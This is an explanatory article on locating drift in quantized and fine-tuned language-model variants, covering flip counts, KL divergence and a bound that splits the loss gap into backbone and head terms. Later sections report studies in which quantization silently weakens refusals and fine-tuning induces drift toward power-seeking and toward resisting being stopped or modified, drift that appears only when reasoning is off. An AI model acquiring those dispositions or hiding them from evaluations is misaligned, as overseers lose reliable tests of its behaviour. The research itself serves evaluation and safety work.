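# Finding which part of a modified language model has drifted from its base checkpoint

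## The parts of a language model and the ways a variant can differ from its base

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Before running a trained model, people usually compress it to fit cheaper hardware or train it further for some task. The result is a variant of the base checkpoint, the saved weights they started with. Suppose a team keeps a dozen quantized and fine-tuned variants of one 8-billion-parameter model, and one variant answers noticeably fewer test questions correctly than the base. Its middle layers may need more bits, its output layer may be damaged, or the fine-tuning may have gone on too long. Any of these could explain the score, so the team does not know which part to repair.

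*PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) treats this as the normal situation. One base model now has dozens of variants, and the usual tests show that a variant has become worse but not which component has drifted. The paper's method compares the internals of a variant with those of its base. To follow it, readers need to know a little about how variants arise, what the components are and how the loss works.

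### How people make variants

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits. *A Method for Layer Bit-Width Allocation in LLM Quantization via Performance Maximization* (Safronov, 2026) quantizes Google's small Gemma-3-1B by rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size. The step size for a row of weights is the row's largest absolute value divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, where b is the number of bits. If the largest absolute value is 1, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.2992 at 8 bits, 0.2857 at 4 bits and 0 at 2 bits.

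Practical low-bit formats reduce the loss by using a separate step for each small group of weights. Three families matter here. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and its "k-quants" round weights in nested blocks. GPTQ uses sample text to choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. BitsAndBytes is a library that rounds weights while loading the model, either to 8-bit integers (INT8) or to one of two 4-bit formats, NF4 and FP4. llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation lists Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at 32.1 GB in its original form and 4.9 GB in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M.

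Pruning removes parts of the network. llama.cpp has an option that deletes whole layers by number. Other methods set individual weights to zero or make the layers narrower.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, which can update every weight. It freezes the original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it as a correction, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 32, the setting in Lin and Sun's experiments, the two thin matrices together hold 262,144 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

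Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The student's base is the checkpoint its training started from, not the teacher, and a student trained from scratch has no base.

### From a token to a probability

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If the text so far is "The capital of France is", the embedding, a table with one row per vocabulary entry, converts the last token, "is", into a vector of 4,096 numbers. That vector then passes through 32 blocks. Each block computes two corrections and adds them to the vector through what are called residual connections. An attention step computes one correction using information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step computes the other using only the vector at the current position. Because the blocks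 add to the vector instead of replacing it, an error that quantization introduces in the third block stays in the running sum and is part of the input to every later block.

A final normalization follows the last block. It divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, producing the feature vector z. The backbone is everything up to and including this normalization. Feature vectors can still differ in length because the learned weights differ from coordinate to coordinate.

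The prediction head (lm_head in most code) is one matrix H with 4,096 rows and 128,256 columns, a column h_j for each token j. The score of token j is the dot product of the features with that column, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

s_j = z · h_j

p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

There is no further layer between the features and the scores, so a change in the features reaches the scores through a fixed linear map, the property that Lin and Sun build on. The head is also big, with about 525 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B, roughly a fifteenth of the model. In Gemma-3-1B, a single matrix serves as both embedding and head, and Safronov gives its size as 576 MB in a model of about 2 GB.

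### Loss, perplexity and the risk gap

The cross-entropy loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With y for that token,

ℓ = −log p_y = log Σ_k exp(s_k) − s_y

Consider a vocabulary of only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", where "Paris" is correct. If the base gives them scores of 5, 3 and 2, "Paris" has a probability of 0.844 and the loss is 0.170. If a variant gives them scores of 4.2, 3.4 and 2.1, the probability falls to 0.636 and the loss rises to 0.452. Suppose that at a second position the base gives the correct token a probability of 0.30 (loss 1.204) and the variant gives it 0.33 (loss 1.109). The mean loss over the two positions is 0.687 for the base and 0.780 for the variant.

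Lin and Sun call the mean loss the risk. If the base has risk R₀ and the variant has risk R₁, the risk gap is |R₁ − R₀|, which is about 0.094 here. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, which is 1.99 for the base and 2.18 for the variant.

The variant in this example is worse at one position and slightly better at the other, so the two changes partly cancel in the mean. Similar cancellation probably happens in real measurements. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Lin and Sun found a risk gap of only 0.0002 for an 8-bit variant of Llama-3.1-8B (GGUF format Q8_0). A copy that differed from the base only in its 16-bit number format had a larger gap, 0.0017, although its features had moved much less than the 8-bit variant's. A risk gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

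The evaluator obtains these losses by teacher forcing. It feeds in a question together with its reference answer, and the model predicts each answer token from the true tokens before it, even where the model would have written something else. Scoring the whole answer takes one pass through the network, while generation takes a pass for each new token. In Lin and Sun's test on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, scoring took 8.9 seconds and generation took 556.7 seconds.

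Besides being faster, teacher forcing makes both models process identical text, so each feature vector of the variant has an exact counterpart in the base and the two can be subtracted. Stacking the vectors as rows gives two matrices, Z₀ and Z₁, with one row per scored token. If each model generated its own text, the texts would diverge at the first different word and the rows would no longer correspond. However, teacher forcing hides how a variant's early mistakes affect what it generates afterwards.

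The reference set, which is the text used for the comparison, has to stay fixed. Lin and Sun drew 512 held-out examples per benchmark for quantized variants and 256 for fine-tuned ones, and used the same examples for every variant of a given base. They scored only the answers, which were a single token on multiple-choice tests, one to five tokens on short-answer tests, and the whole worked solution on GSM8K.

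### Detecting a change and locating it

Detective measures show whether a variant has changed or become worse. They include accuracy, perplexity, the risk gap, counts of flipped answers and divergences between the two models' output probabilities. For example, Debian's manual page for *llama-quantize* lists how much each format raises the perplexity of Llama-3-8B, including 0.0026 for Q8_0, 0.1754 for Q4_K_M and 3.5199 for Q2_K. The list can help someone choose which file to download, but it is of little help in finding what went wrong inside the Q2_K file.

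A diagnostic evaluation shows which part changed and how. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) likewise argues that, in addition to task scores, developers need structural measurements that show where quantization error enters and how it spreads.

Two variants of Llama-3.1-8B in Lin and Sun's results illustrate the difference. On MMLU the NF4 variant has a risk gap of 0.0750 and the 3-bit GGUF variant Q3_K_M has one of 0.0808, so by this measure they are about equally damaged. Inside, they are not alike. The NF4 variant still has the base's own head, and its features have become almost 4% longer. In the Q3_K_M variant the features are only about 1% longer, but the head has changed too. (In both, most of the difference between the features lies in their geometry, not in their length.)

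A change can sit in one of three places, and a small calculation shows why the output alone does not separate them. Let the features have two coordinates, z = (1.5, 0.5), and let the head's column for "Paris" be (3, 1). The score is 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. Each of the following changes lowers it to 4.2:

- **Activation scale.** The feature vector keeps its direction but shrinks by 16%, to (1.26, 0.42).
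- **Backbone geometry.** The feature vector keeps its length but turns, to about (0.99, 1.23).
- **Prediction head.** The features stay as they were, and the column for "Paris" becomes (2.5, 0.9).

Scale and geometry both describe the backbone's output, so a change in either comes from the weights before the head. Scale is the root-mean-square length of all the feature vectors over thousands of tokens, and geometry is how those vectors are arranged once their overall length is factored out. Lin and Sun derive an upper bound on the risk gap from these quantities, with a separate contribution from each of the three.

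### Which procedures change which parts

Knowing how someone made a variant already rules out some locations. The table gives the usual defaults.

| Procedure | Backbone | Prediction head |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF k-quants | Rounds most weights, but not the normalization weights | Rounds it, usually to 6 bits |
| GPTQ | Rounds the linear layers inside the blocks | Leaves it alone |
| BitsAndBytes (INT8, NF4, FP4) | Rounds the linear layers | Leaves it alone |
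| Layer pruning | Deletes blocks | Leaves it alone |
| LoRA | Adds low-rank corrections to chosen layers | Freezes it |
| Full fine-tuning | Can change every weight | Can change it |
| Distillation | Can change every weight | Can change it |

Activation scale has no column because it is not a set of weights. Any procedure that alters the backbone can shift it.

The GGUF row matters in practice because most people who use llama.cpp run quantized files rather than full-precision ones, according to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026). In llama.cpp's source file *llama-quant.cpp*, the head is stored by default in the 6-bit Q6_K format for all k-quants from Q2_K to Q6_K, and in 8 bits for Q8_0. A Q2_K file therefore mixes formats. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, it uses 6 bits for the head, 4 bits for one of the attention matrices in each block and 3 bits for some of the others, and it averages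 3.16 bits per weight by llama.cpp's count.

Some models use the same matrix for the embedding and the head. llama.cpp stores this matrix in the format it would use for the head, so the rounding also changes the vectors that enter the first block. Restoring the head in such a model would also change the backbone's input. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't have this problem because its embedding and head are separate matrices.

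By default, BitsAndBytes keeps the last lm_head in its original number format in models that generate text, according to Hugging Face's *Quantization* reference for its Transformers library. The same reference describes GPTQ as working on the linear layers inside the transformer blocks, which do not include the head. Neither method changed the head in Lin and Sun's experiments.

All of these are defaults that users can override. llama.cpp has one option that leaves the head unquantized and another that sets its format. With LoRA, a user who lists lm_head under "modules_to_save" trains the whole head alongside the adapter, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains. Raschka, in *where to insert lora adapters*, associates adapters on the embedding or the head with specialized vocabulary or output, so the exception is narrow. Comparing a downloaded file's head directly with the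 base model's is safer than inferring its state from the name of the method.

Lin and Sun tested quantized variants and LoRA variants with a frozen head, so the evidence covers only part of the table. They did not test pruned models, and they left for future work full fine-tuning and distillation, where the features and head can change together.

### What a diagnosis requires

The comparison first requires access to the weights of both models. A commercial service that returns text, or even token probabilities, does not reveal the features or the head.

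Both models also need the same hidden dimension, the number of coordinates in a feature vector, because subtracting one vector from another requires equal lengths. This excludes variants with pruned width and many comparisons between a distilled student and a larger teacher. Comparing the heads also requires matching vocabularies, which some variants lack because their fine-tuners added tokens.

The easiest requirement to get wrong is that the base must be the variant's direct parent. Lin and Sun's default comparison matches features coordinate by coordinate, which makes sense because a variant inherits its coordinates from its base. There is no reason to expect coordinate 700 to represent the same thing in two independently trained models, even if their widths agree. The error is less obvious when the models are closely related. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B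 have the same width and vocabulary size, but Lin and Sun treat them as two separate bases. Comparing a quantized Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-8B-Base would produce no error message, but the result would mix the effect of rounding with that of instruction tuning. Similarly, a quantized copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B should be compared with the distilled model it came from, not with Llama-3.1-8B.

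## What accuracy, perplexity and output divergence show and miss

Suppose a base model and its 4-bit variant answer the same 1,000 questions. The variant gets 60 questions wrong that the base got right, and 57 right that the base got wrong. Accuracy falls by 0.3 points, although 117 answers, or 11.7%, change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy would fall by the same amount if the variant had lost three correct answers and gained none.

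The accuracy figure is correct, and it may be enough for someone who only needs a certain share of right answers, but it is poor evidence about small changes. If each of the 117 changed verdicts was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a net change of about 11 questions (the square root of 117) would be ordinary chance variation. A fall of three therefore doesn't show that the variant is worse, and it certainly doesn't show that the variant behaves like its base.

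### Flips, and why they nearly balance

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the count of changed verdicts for compressed large language models, under the name "flips". It proposed this count together with KL divergence, a measure of distance between probabilities, defined below. Xu and colleagues had proposed similar "loyalty" measures in 2021 for compressed copies of BERT, an earlier and smaller language model.

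Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit model, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only an 8-bit GPTQ variant had a negligible number of flips. Deleting layers and pruning weights also raised flips steadily but barely changed accuracy. These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the MMLU figures by a further 43%.

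The gains nearly match the losses, even though on a four-option question any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has only about one chance in three of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Rounding changes an answer more easily when the margin is small, so it changes a larger share of the wrong answers. A 4-bit BitsAndBytes variant changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

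If that model got 600 of 1,000 questions right, the variant would lose 30 of those right answers and change 53 of the 400 wrong ones. If one in three of the changed wrong answers became correct, the variant would gain about 18 right answers. Accuracy would fall by 1.2 points, while 48 answers would flip between right and wrong. In practice, more than a third of the changed wrong answers usually become correct because the options are not equally likely, so the gains and losses are closer together.

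Perplexity has a similar weakness, because gains and losses at different tokens can cancel, as they do in the risk gap. Adding symmetric noise to the tokens' log-probabilities leaves their expected mean unchanged, however large the noise. Dutta and colleagues plotted the token-by-token differences for four quantization schemes, and the differences looked roughly like such noise.

Whether the flips matter depends on how the model is used. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, GPT-4 scored the 70-billion-parameter model 7.43 out of 10 in 16 bits and 7.02 in the 4-bit BitsAndBytes format. Some smaller models scored slightly higher after quantization, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the judging. They treat flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, though the change may not be visible in a particular task. They accept that accuracy may be sufficient if the task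 closely resembles the benchmark.

### KL divergence and total variation

A flip registers only when a change is large enough to alter the answer. Divergences compare the probabilities themselves. Let p₀(v) and p₁(v) be the probabilities that the base and the variant give to token v at one position. Then

KL = Σ_v p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p₁(v)]

TV = ½ Σ_v |p₀(v) − p₁(v)|

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and TV is the total variation. Evaluators usually average each over all the positions in a text.

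In the earlier three-token example, the base gives "Paris", "Lyon" and "the" probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the variant gives them 0.636, 0.286 and 0.078. The total variation is 0.208, the probability that moved from "Paris" to the other two. The KL divergence is 0.108 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. "Paris" is still the top-ranked token, so there is no flip.

Neither divergence can be negative at any position, so an improvement in one place can't cancel a deterioration in another. Neither needs a correct answer, so both work on any text. But they measure distance from the base, so they don't show whether a variant has become better or worse.

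In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) worked out how many changed decisions a given divergence implies. The study covers 802 copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, altered in nine ways that include rounding, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise to the weights. Each base model and its altered copy scored the same text by teacher forcing. A decision counts as changed, or flipped, when the two models rank different tokens first at the same position, regardless of which token is correct.

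The fraction of top-ranked tokens that changed, divided by the mean total variation, had a median of 1.05 across the copies and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of them. A mean total variation of 0.04 therefore means that roughly 4% of the top-ranked tokens have changed, and the conversion needs no fitted constant.

A case with two competing tokens shows why the ratio is close to 1. Let g be the gap between their scores. The leader's probability is then σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Compression shifts the gap by a small amount Δ, and the top token changes if the shift goes against the leader and exceeds the gap. Suppose that gaps near zero are evenly spread, with density ρ, and that shifts go for and against the leader equally often. Then

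flip rate ≈ ½ ρ E|Δ|

where E|Δ| is the average size of the shift. The same shift changes the leader's probability by about σ′(g)|Δ|, and with two tokens this is the total variation at that position. To average over all gaps, one multiplies ρ E|Δ| by the area under σ′ from zero upwards, which is σ(∞) − σ(0) = ½. So the mean total variation is also about ½ ρ E|Δ|, and the ratio is 1. In real models, wide gaps are rarer than this assumes, and tokens outside the top two carry some of the total variation. Felicio found that these two departures largely offset each other.

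The top token at a position can change only if the total variation there is at least half of that token's lead in probability. In the example, "Paris" leads "Lyon" by 0.730 in the base, so changing the top token would need a total variation of at least 0.365, and the actual value is 0.208.

### Why KL misleads across reports

For small changes, KL is about half the variance of the score shifts, so doubling every shift quadruples KL but only doubles the number of flips. Flips therefore grow with the square root of KL, and a large reduction in KL comes with a proportionally smaller reduction in flips. In Felicio's results for Gemma-3 models, quantization-aware training, which trains a model to tolerate rounding, cut KL to between 0.29 and 0.57 of its value under ordinary quantization, but cut the flip rate only to between 0.55 and 0.77.

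The square root causes a second difficulty, because reports average KL over all positions before anyone takes the root. Two texts of 100 tokens can both have a mean KL of 0.01 when the first has a KL of 0.01 at every position and the second has 0.25 at four positions and zero at the rest. If the flip rate at each position is proportional to the root of its KL, the first text should have five times as many flips, since its roots average 0.1 and those of the second average 0.02.

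In solutions to GSM8K problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, while in ordinary prose the divergence is spread more evenly across tokens. The number of flips per unit of √KL varied about fourfold across Felicio's models and texts.

Felicio tested how this affects comparisons using pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The table shows how often the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence.

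| Copies compared | KL in the wrong order | Total variation in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Same base, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same base, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different bases and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL works well for comparing a dozen variants of one base on one reference set, but total variation is better for comparing figures from two published reports, if the reports give it.

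The near-unit ratio also held in two tests with predictions fixed in advance. On a new set of programming solutions, it held for all eight models, with values from 0.98 to 1.05, while three predictions about KL failed in at least half of the models. On three new models, 37 of 38 checkpoints made with working quantization software stayed within the earlier range, though the ratio fell to about 0.91 on code for one model. Felicio did not test fine-tuning or distillation. The argument relies on score shifts behaving like random noise, but fine-tuning pushes a model in a chosen direction, so the ratio should not be assumed to hold for LoRA variants.

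Neither a count of changed tokens nor KL divergence shows whether the changes help or hurt accuracy, so the task itself still has to be tested. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B with two methods to the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K, with nearly equal flip rates. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which also considers how active each weight's inputs are, raised it by 4.8 points.

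### Small net changes on production tasks

The same pattern appears outside academic benchmarks. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested compressed models on five tasks at Hostinger, a web-hosting company. Their two base models, Qwen3-30B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. They made eight compressed models by removing a quarter or half of the experts, either deleting them or merging them into others. Every model answered the same 2,000 requests per task.

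Deleting a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts lowered its pass rate for sorting shop products into categories from 81.7% to 80.7%, a change within the noise. The pruned model failed where its base had passed on 4.8% of requests, and passed where its base had failed on 3.8%. It chose a different category from its base on 22.0% of requests, but only 8.6% of the pass/fail verdicts changed, since a product can have more than one acceptable category. Which number matters depends on the user, and a shop that already has thousands of categorized products may care about the 22%.

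Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with quality. Qwen3-30B's score for writing marketing emails rose from 26.1 to 51.3 out of 100 after the same quarter of its experts was deleted. The base model often left out an outer HTML tag that the scoring rules required, and the compressed model left it out less often. When Rasymas and Kvedaras relaxed two formatting rules, including this one, the base model scored 70.2 and the compressed model 71.1.

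Published benchmark averages are about the same for deleting experts and merging them, but when the number of experts was cut by a quarter, deletion kept 93.6% of Qwen3-30B's quality on the two writing tasks and merging kept 62.5%. The merged model's output probabilities diverged further from the base's than the deletion model's did in all 20 matched comparisons, and its quality was also lower in 18 of them. Cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable the compressed model's answers are under the base model, ranked the two methods in the same order. The evidence is limited to two base models, but it suggests that output divergence from the base can reveal damage that benchmark averages don't show.

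### Perplexity and changes inside the model

Perplexity can even improve while a model's internal activity changes considerably. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a model's internal vector into thousands of components, most of them inactive on any given token. Researchers use these components to interpret models because many respond to a recognizable subject or pattern. The components are usually called features, but we call them "SAE features" to distinguish them from the feature vectors that enter the prediction head.

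Duan used a fixed SAE, built for layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, to compare the base model with its rounded copies. All the models processed the same 500,000 tokens, and Duan calculated the correlation between each SAE feature's activity in the base and in each copy. Duan classed a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. Duan also measured perplexity in two ways, on short separate blocks of text and with a longer sliding window that gave the model more context.

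| Bits | Perplexity change, short blocks | Perplexity change, sliding window | SAE features that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.62% | +0.82% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.65% | −6.49% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +3.99% | −3.45% | 51.3% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved by either method, while 18.7% of the active SAE features degraded. At 6 bits, whether perplexity rose or fell depended on the method, and nearly half of the features had degraded, although none counted as damaged. Comparing the smaller Pythia-70M with itself gave perfect correlations, so the procedure doesn't itself create drift.

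The base model's perplexity was 459 on short blocks and 46 with the sliding window, both high for a model of this size, so the improvement may be partly due to the test conditions. The survival rate also depends on the threshold. For Pythia-70M at 6 bits, it is 80% with a threshold of 0.8 and 44% with a threshold of 0.95. Duan did not test whether the degraded features affected behaviour. The study is therefore good evidence that an interpretation of the base model may not carry over to its quantized copy, but weaker evidence that users would notice a difference.

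Duan also pruned Gemma-2-2B until its perplexity (487) was close to that of the 6-bit copy (477). After pruning, 38.6% of the SAE features survived, compared with 51.3% after rounding, so two variants with similar perplexity had changed by different amounts at the same layer. The two methods still affected largely the same features.

### Safety behaviour in compressed models

Refusing harmful requests is a small part of what a chat model does, so a general quality score can easily miss a change in refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for such cases among 51 combinations of model and format, from six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. A combination counted as a "hidden danger" if quality, measured by coherence and similarity to reference texts, fell by no more than 2 points while the refusal rate fell by at least 10.

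Nine combinations met the definition, with refusal rates falling by 12 to 68 points, and a tenth came close. Seven of the nine were among the 11 variants made with GPTQ or AWQ, a method that protects the weights with the greatest effect on a layer's output. In one of them, a GPTQ variant of Llama-3.2-3B, the main quality score did not change while the refusal rate fell by 20.9 points. The GGUF formats Q5_K_M and Q6_K changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points on every model, according to the study's main judge. That judge was a language model, but a second, stronger one confirmed all ten cases.

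*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, a 2025 paper on quantization methods, credits Kharinaev and colleagues with discovering earlier that quantized models can return to unsafe behaviour even when their perplexity is low.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about counting flips. In three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, 8-bit rounding changed the safety label on 3.0% to 10.1% of the replies, but the rate of harmful replies did not shift significantly in any of them. Many replies were so close to the line between complying and refusing that a tiny disturbance could push them either way. A changed label on one request therefore shows very little, and Kaya compares each 4-bit result with the 8-bit one.

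By that standard, two of the 4-bit variants had changed, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with a set of adversarial requests fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, though it also refused more harmless requests with similar wording. In a different test, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 6.2 points more often. Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffled rounding errors and random noise had effects that averaged close to zero, so the direction of the shift came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. At half strength, the real errors still lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, with almost no change in the likelihood it assigned to ordinary text.

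Llama-3.2-3B refused less in Kadadekar's GPTQ and AWQ variants but more in Kaya's default 4-bit variant. Both results can be right, because the two studies used different quantization software and different requests. In both studies, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format changed refusal little. Kaya reports that Kharinaev and colleagues' 2025 audit of 66 quantized variants found no method that was consistently safest. A format's bit count is evidently not enough to predict its effect on refusal.

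The same cancellation occurs in social bias scores. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that where the overall bias score had not changed significantly, 13% to 14% of responses flipped on two bias tests and 21% on a third. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) later summarized that work, reporting changes in aggregate scores of between −1.1% and +1.6% across 50 quantized models, with differences between demographic groups of up to 18.6%.

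One remedy is to count flips in a single direction. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies rounding of the intermediate results that a model stores while generating. It reports the share of requests refused by the base model that the compressed model accepts. New refusals can't offset new acceptances in this figure, and requests that the base never refused don't dilute it. This figure still needs a comparison like Kaya's, because harmless disturbances also produce some one-way flips.

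Internal measurements can also miss changes in behaviour. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal vectors that separates requests it refuses from requests it accepts. In Kadadekar's GPTQ and AWQ variants, this direction stayed almost the same as in the base (cosine similarity above 0.97), even where refusal had collapsed. An internal measurement can help explain a change in behaviour only if it is relevant to that behaviour.

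### Drift that appears only without reasoning

All these comparisons need to separate real change from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a behavioural test with an estimate of its precision. A "disposition" here is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. The test has 30 questions on whether a model seeks resources or influence beyond its task and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. It also includes 35 plainly harmful requests.

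Each model answered every prompt twice. The two samples from the same model should show no difference, but on the self-interest questions they differed by 0.6 points on average. Kaplan used this variation to calculate the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which was about 3 to 11 points for the first two sets and 11 to 23 for the harmful requests. A finding of no drift is therefore much weaker for refusal than for self-interest. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

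Kaplan then deliberately created drift, mainly in Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the model with LoRA on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, and compared them with a copy trained only on correct answers. This comparison matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

With 75% harmful answers in the training data and reasoning switched on, the share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell by 1.2 points, well within the noise. With the same weights and reasoning switched off, it fell by 30.4 points. In a separate experiment, even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, reduced the drift from about 21 points to 5. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has no reasoning phase, the share fell by 18.6 points after the same training.

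The model's internal state had changed too. Along a direction associated with power-seeking, the 75% copy had moved 71% as far as a copy trained entirely on harmful answers. But training on correct advice alone had moved the model about twice as far along this direction as adding the harmful answers did, without making its behaviour worse. Measuring movement along this direction could detect that the weights had changed, but finding how much of the change was harmful required a matched comparison.

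A result from an output test therefore applies only to the settings of that test. If a variant can reason, finding no drift with reasoning on does not rule out drift with reasoning off. Averaging over different dispositions can also hide drift. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven dispositions did not change, even though two of them had shifted.

### Why the output cannot show where the change is

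Better statistics and more careful tests can establish that a variant has changed, by how much, and in which kinds of behaviour, but they cannot in general locate the change within the model. The earlier calculation for "Paris" showed this for a single score, and the location can remain ambiguous even when the whole output is examined.

For all positions together, the scores in Lin and Sun's setup are S = ZH. Suppose that in one variant the backbone has changed so that every feature vector is multiplied by the same matrix M, while the head is intact. In another variant the features are intact and the head has become MH₀. Their scores are

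(Z₀M)H₀ = Z₀(MH₀)

and these are equal for every token at every position. Accuracy, perplexity, flips, KL and total variation are then equal too, and so are the answers the two models write, wherever the same relation holds. The simplest such M shrinks everything by the same percentage.

Real damage to a backbone usually varies from token to token in ways that no single matrix can reproduce, so a full record of the scores might give some clue to its origin. But perplexity and mean KL each reduce thousands of positions to one number, which many different kinds of damage can produce.

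The difference matters for repair. Restoring the base's head would completely fix the variant with the altered head, but it would change nothing in the other variant, which already has the base's head.

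## How the loss difference is divided into scale, shape and head

Anyone who has the weights of both models can compare the features and the heads directly, which removes the ambiguity in the scores. Lin and Sun's method, PRISM, uses them to calculate an upper limit on the risk gap:

|R₁ − R₀| ≤ δ + γ

The feature term δ measures change in the backbone's output and has two parts, one for scale and one for shape. The head term γ measures change in the prediction head.

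The scale, shape and head terms are parts of the upper limit on the loss difference, not of the difference itself. PRISM measures how far each component has moved and calculates the largest change in loss that the movement could have caused. If a variant's mean loss is 0.366 higher than its base's, PRISM can't assign 0.34 of that to the backbone and the rest to the head.

### A hybrid of the two models

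A variant may differ from its base in its features and its head at once. To deal with one difference at a time, Lin and Sun introduce a hybrid model, in which the base's head reads the variant's features. The hybrid has the same head as the base and the same features as the variant. If R_hyb is its mean loss, the triangle inequality gives

|R₁ − R₀| ≤ |R_hyb − R₀| + |R₁ − R_hyb|

Only the features change between the base and the hybrid, and only the head changes between the hybrid and the variant.

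In the earlier "Paris" example, let the base head's columns for "Lyon" and "the" be (2, 0) and (1, 1), which gives the same scores of 5, 3 and 2. In the variant, the features have shrunk by 16% and the column for "Paris" has also changed.

| Model | Features | Column for "Paris" | Score of "Paris" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) | 5.00 | 0.170 |
| Hybrid | (1.26, 0.42) | (3, 1) | 4.20 | 0.237 |
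| Variant | (1.26, 0.42) | (2.5, 0.9) | 3.53 | 0.420 |

The change in features raises the loss by about 0.07, and the change in the head raises it by a further 0.18. The sizes of these two steps add up to the whole gap of 0.25 because both changes make the model worse. If the variant's column for "Paris" were (3.2, 1.1) instead, the change in the head would lower the loss by about 0.06, and the variant's loss would be 0.181, only 0.01 above the base's. The limit given by the triangle inequality is the sum of the step sizes, so it does not shrink when two faults cancel.

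The general method first multiplies the variant's features by an alignment matrix W, a square matrix that can turn them to match the base's more closely. The hybrid's scores are then z₁WH₀. Lin and Sun set W to the identity matrix by default, which leaves the features unchanged, as in the table. The formulas below keep W because a different W changes where a fault appears.

The opposite hybrid, which applies the variant's head to the base's features, would also give a valid limit. But the constant in the next step comes from the hybrid's head, so using the base's head keeps that constant the same for every variant of one base.

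### How much a change in features can move the loss

The next task is to limit the step from base to hybrid. Both use the head H₀, whose columns are the token vectors h_j. With y as the correct token, the loss at features z is

ℓ(z) = log Σ_k exp(z · h_k) − z · h_y

The gradient of this function is a vector whose length is the steepest rate at which the loss can change as z moves. Differentiating the logarithm gives an average of the token vectors weighted by their probabilities, and differentiating the last term gives h_y. So

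∇ℓ = Σ_j p_j h_j − h_y = Σ_j p_j (h_j − h_y)

where the second form follows because the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient is the arrow from the correct token's vector to the average of all the token vectors. If the model is already sure of the right answer, the average sits almost on top of h_y and the gradient is close to zero.

The term for the correct token vanishes, and the weights on the others add up to 1 − p_y. The length of the gradient is therefore at most (1 − p_y) times the largest distance from h_y to another token vector. Lin and Sun replace this with a limit that holds for any text and any probabilities:

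K_feat = max over j, k of ‖h_j − h_k‖

This is the largest distance between any two token vectors in the base's head. In the example it is 2, the distance from "Paris" to "the", while the actual gradient at the base's features has length only 0.23.

Because the slope never exceeds K_feat, moving the features a distance D changes the loss by at most K_feat × D. The features in the table moved by 0.253, so the loss could have changed by at most 0.51, and it actually changed by 0.07.

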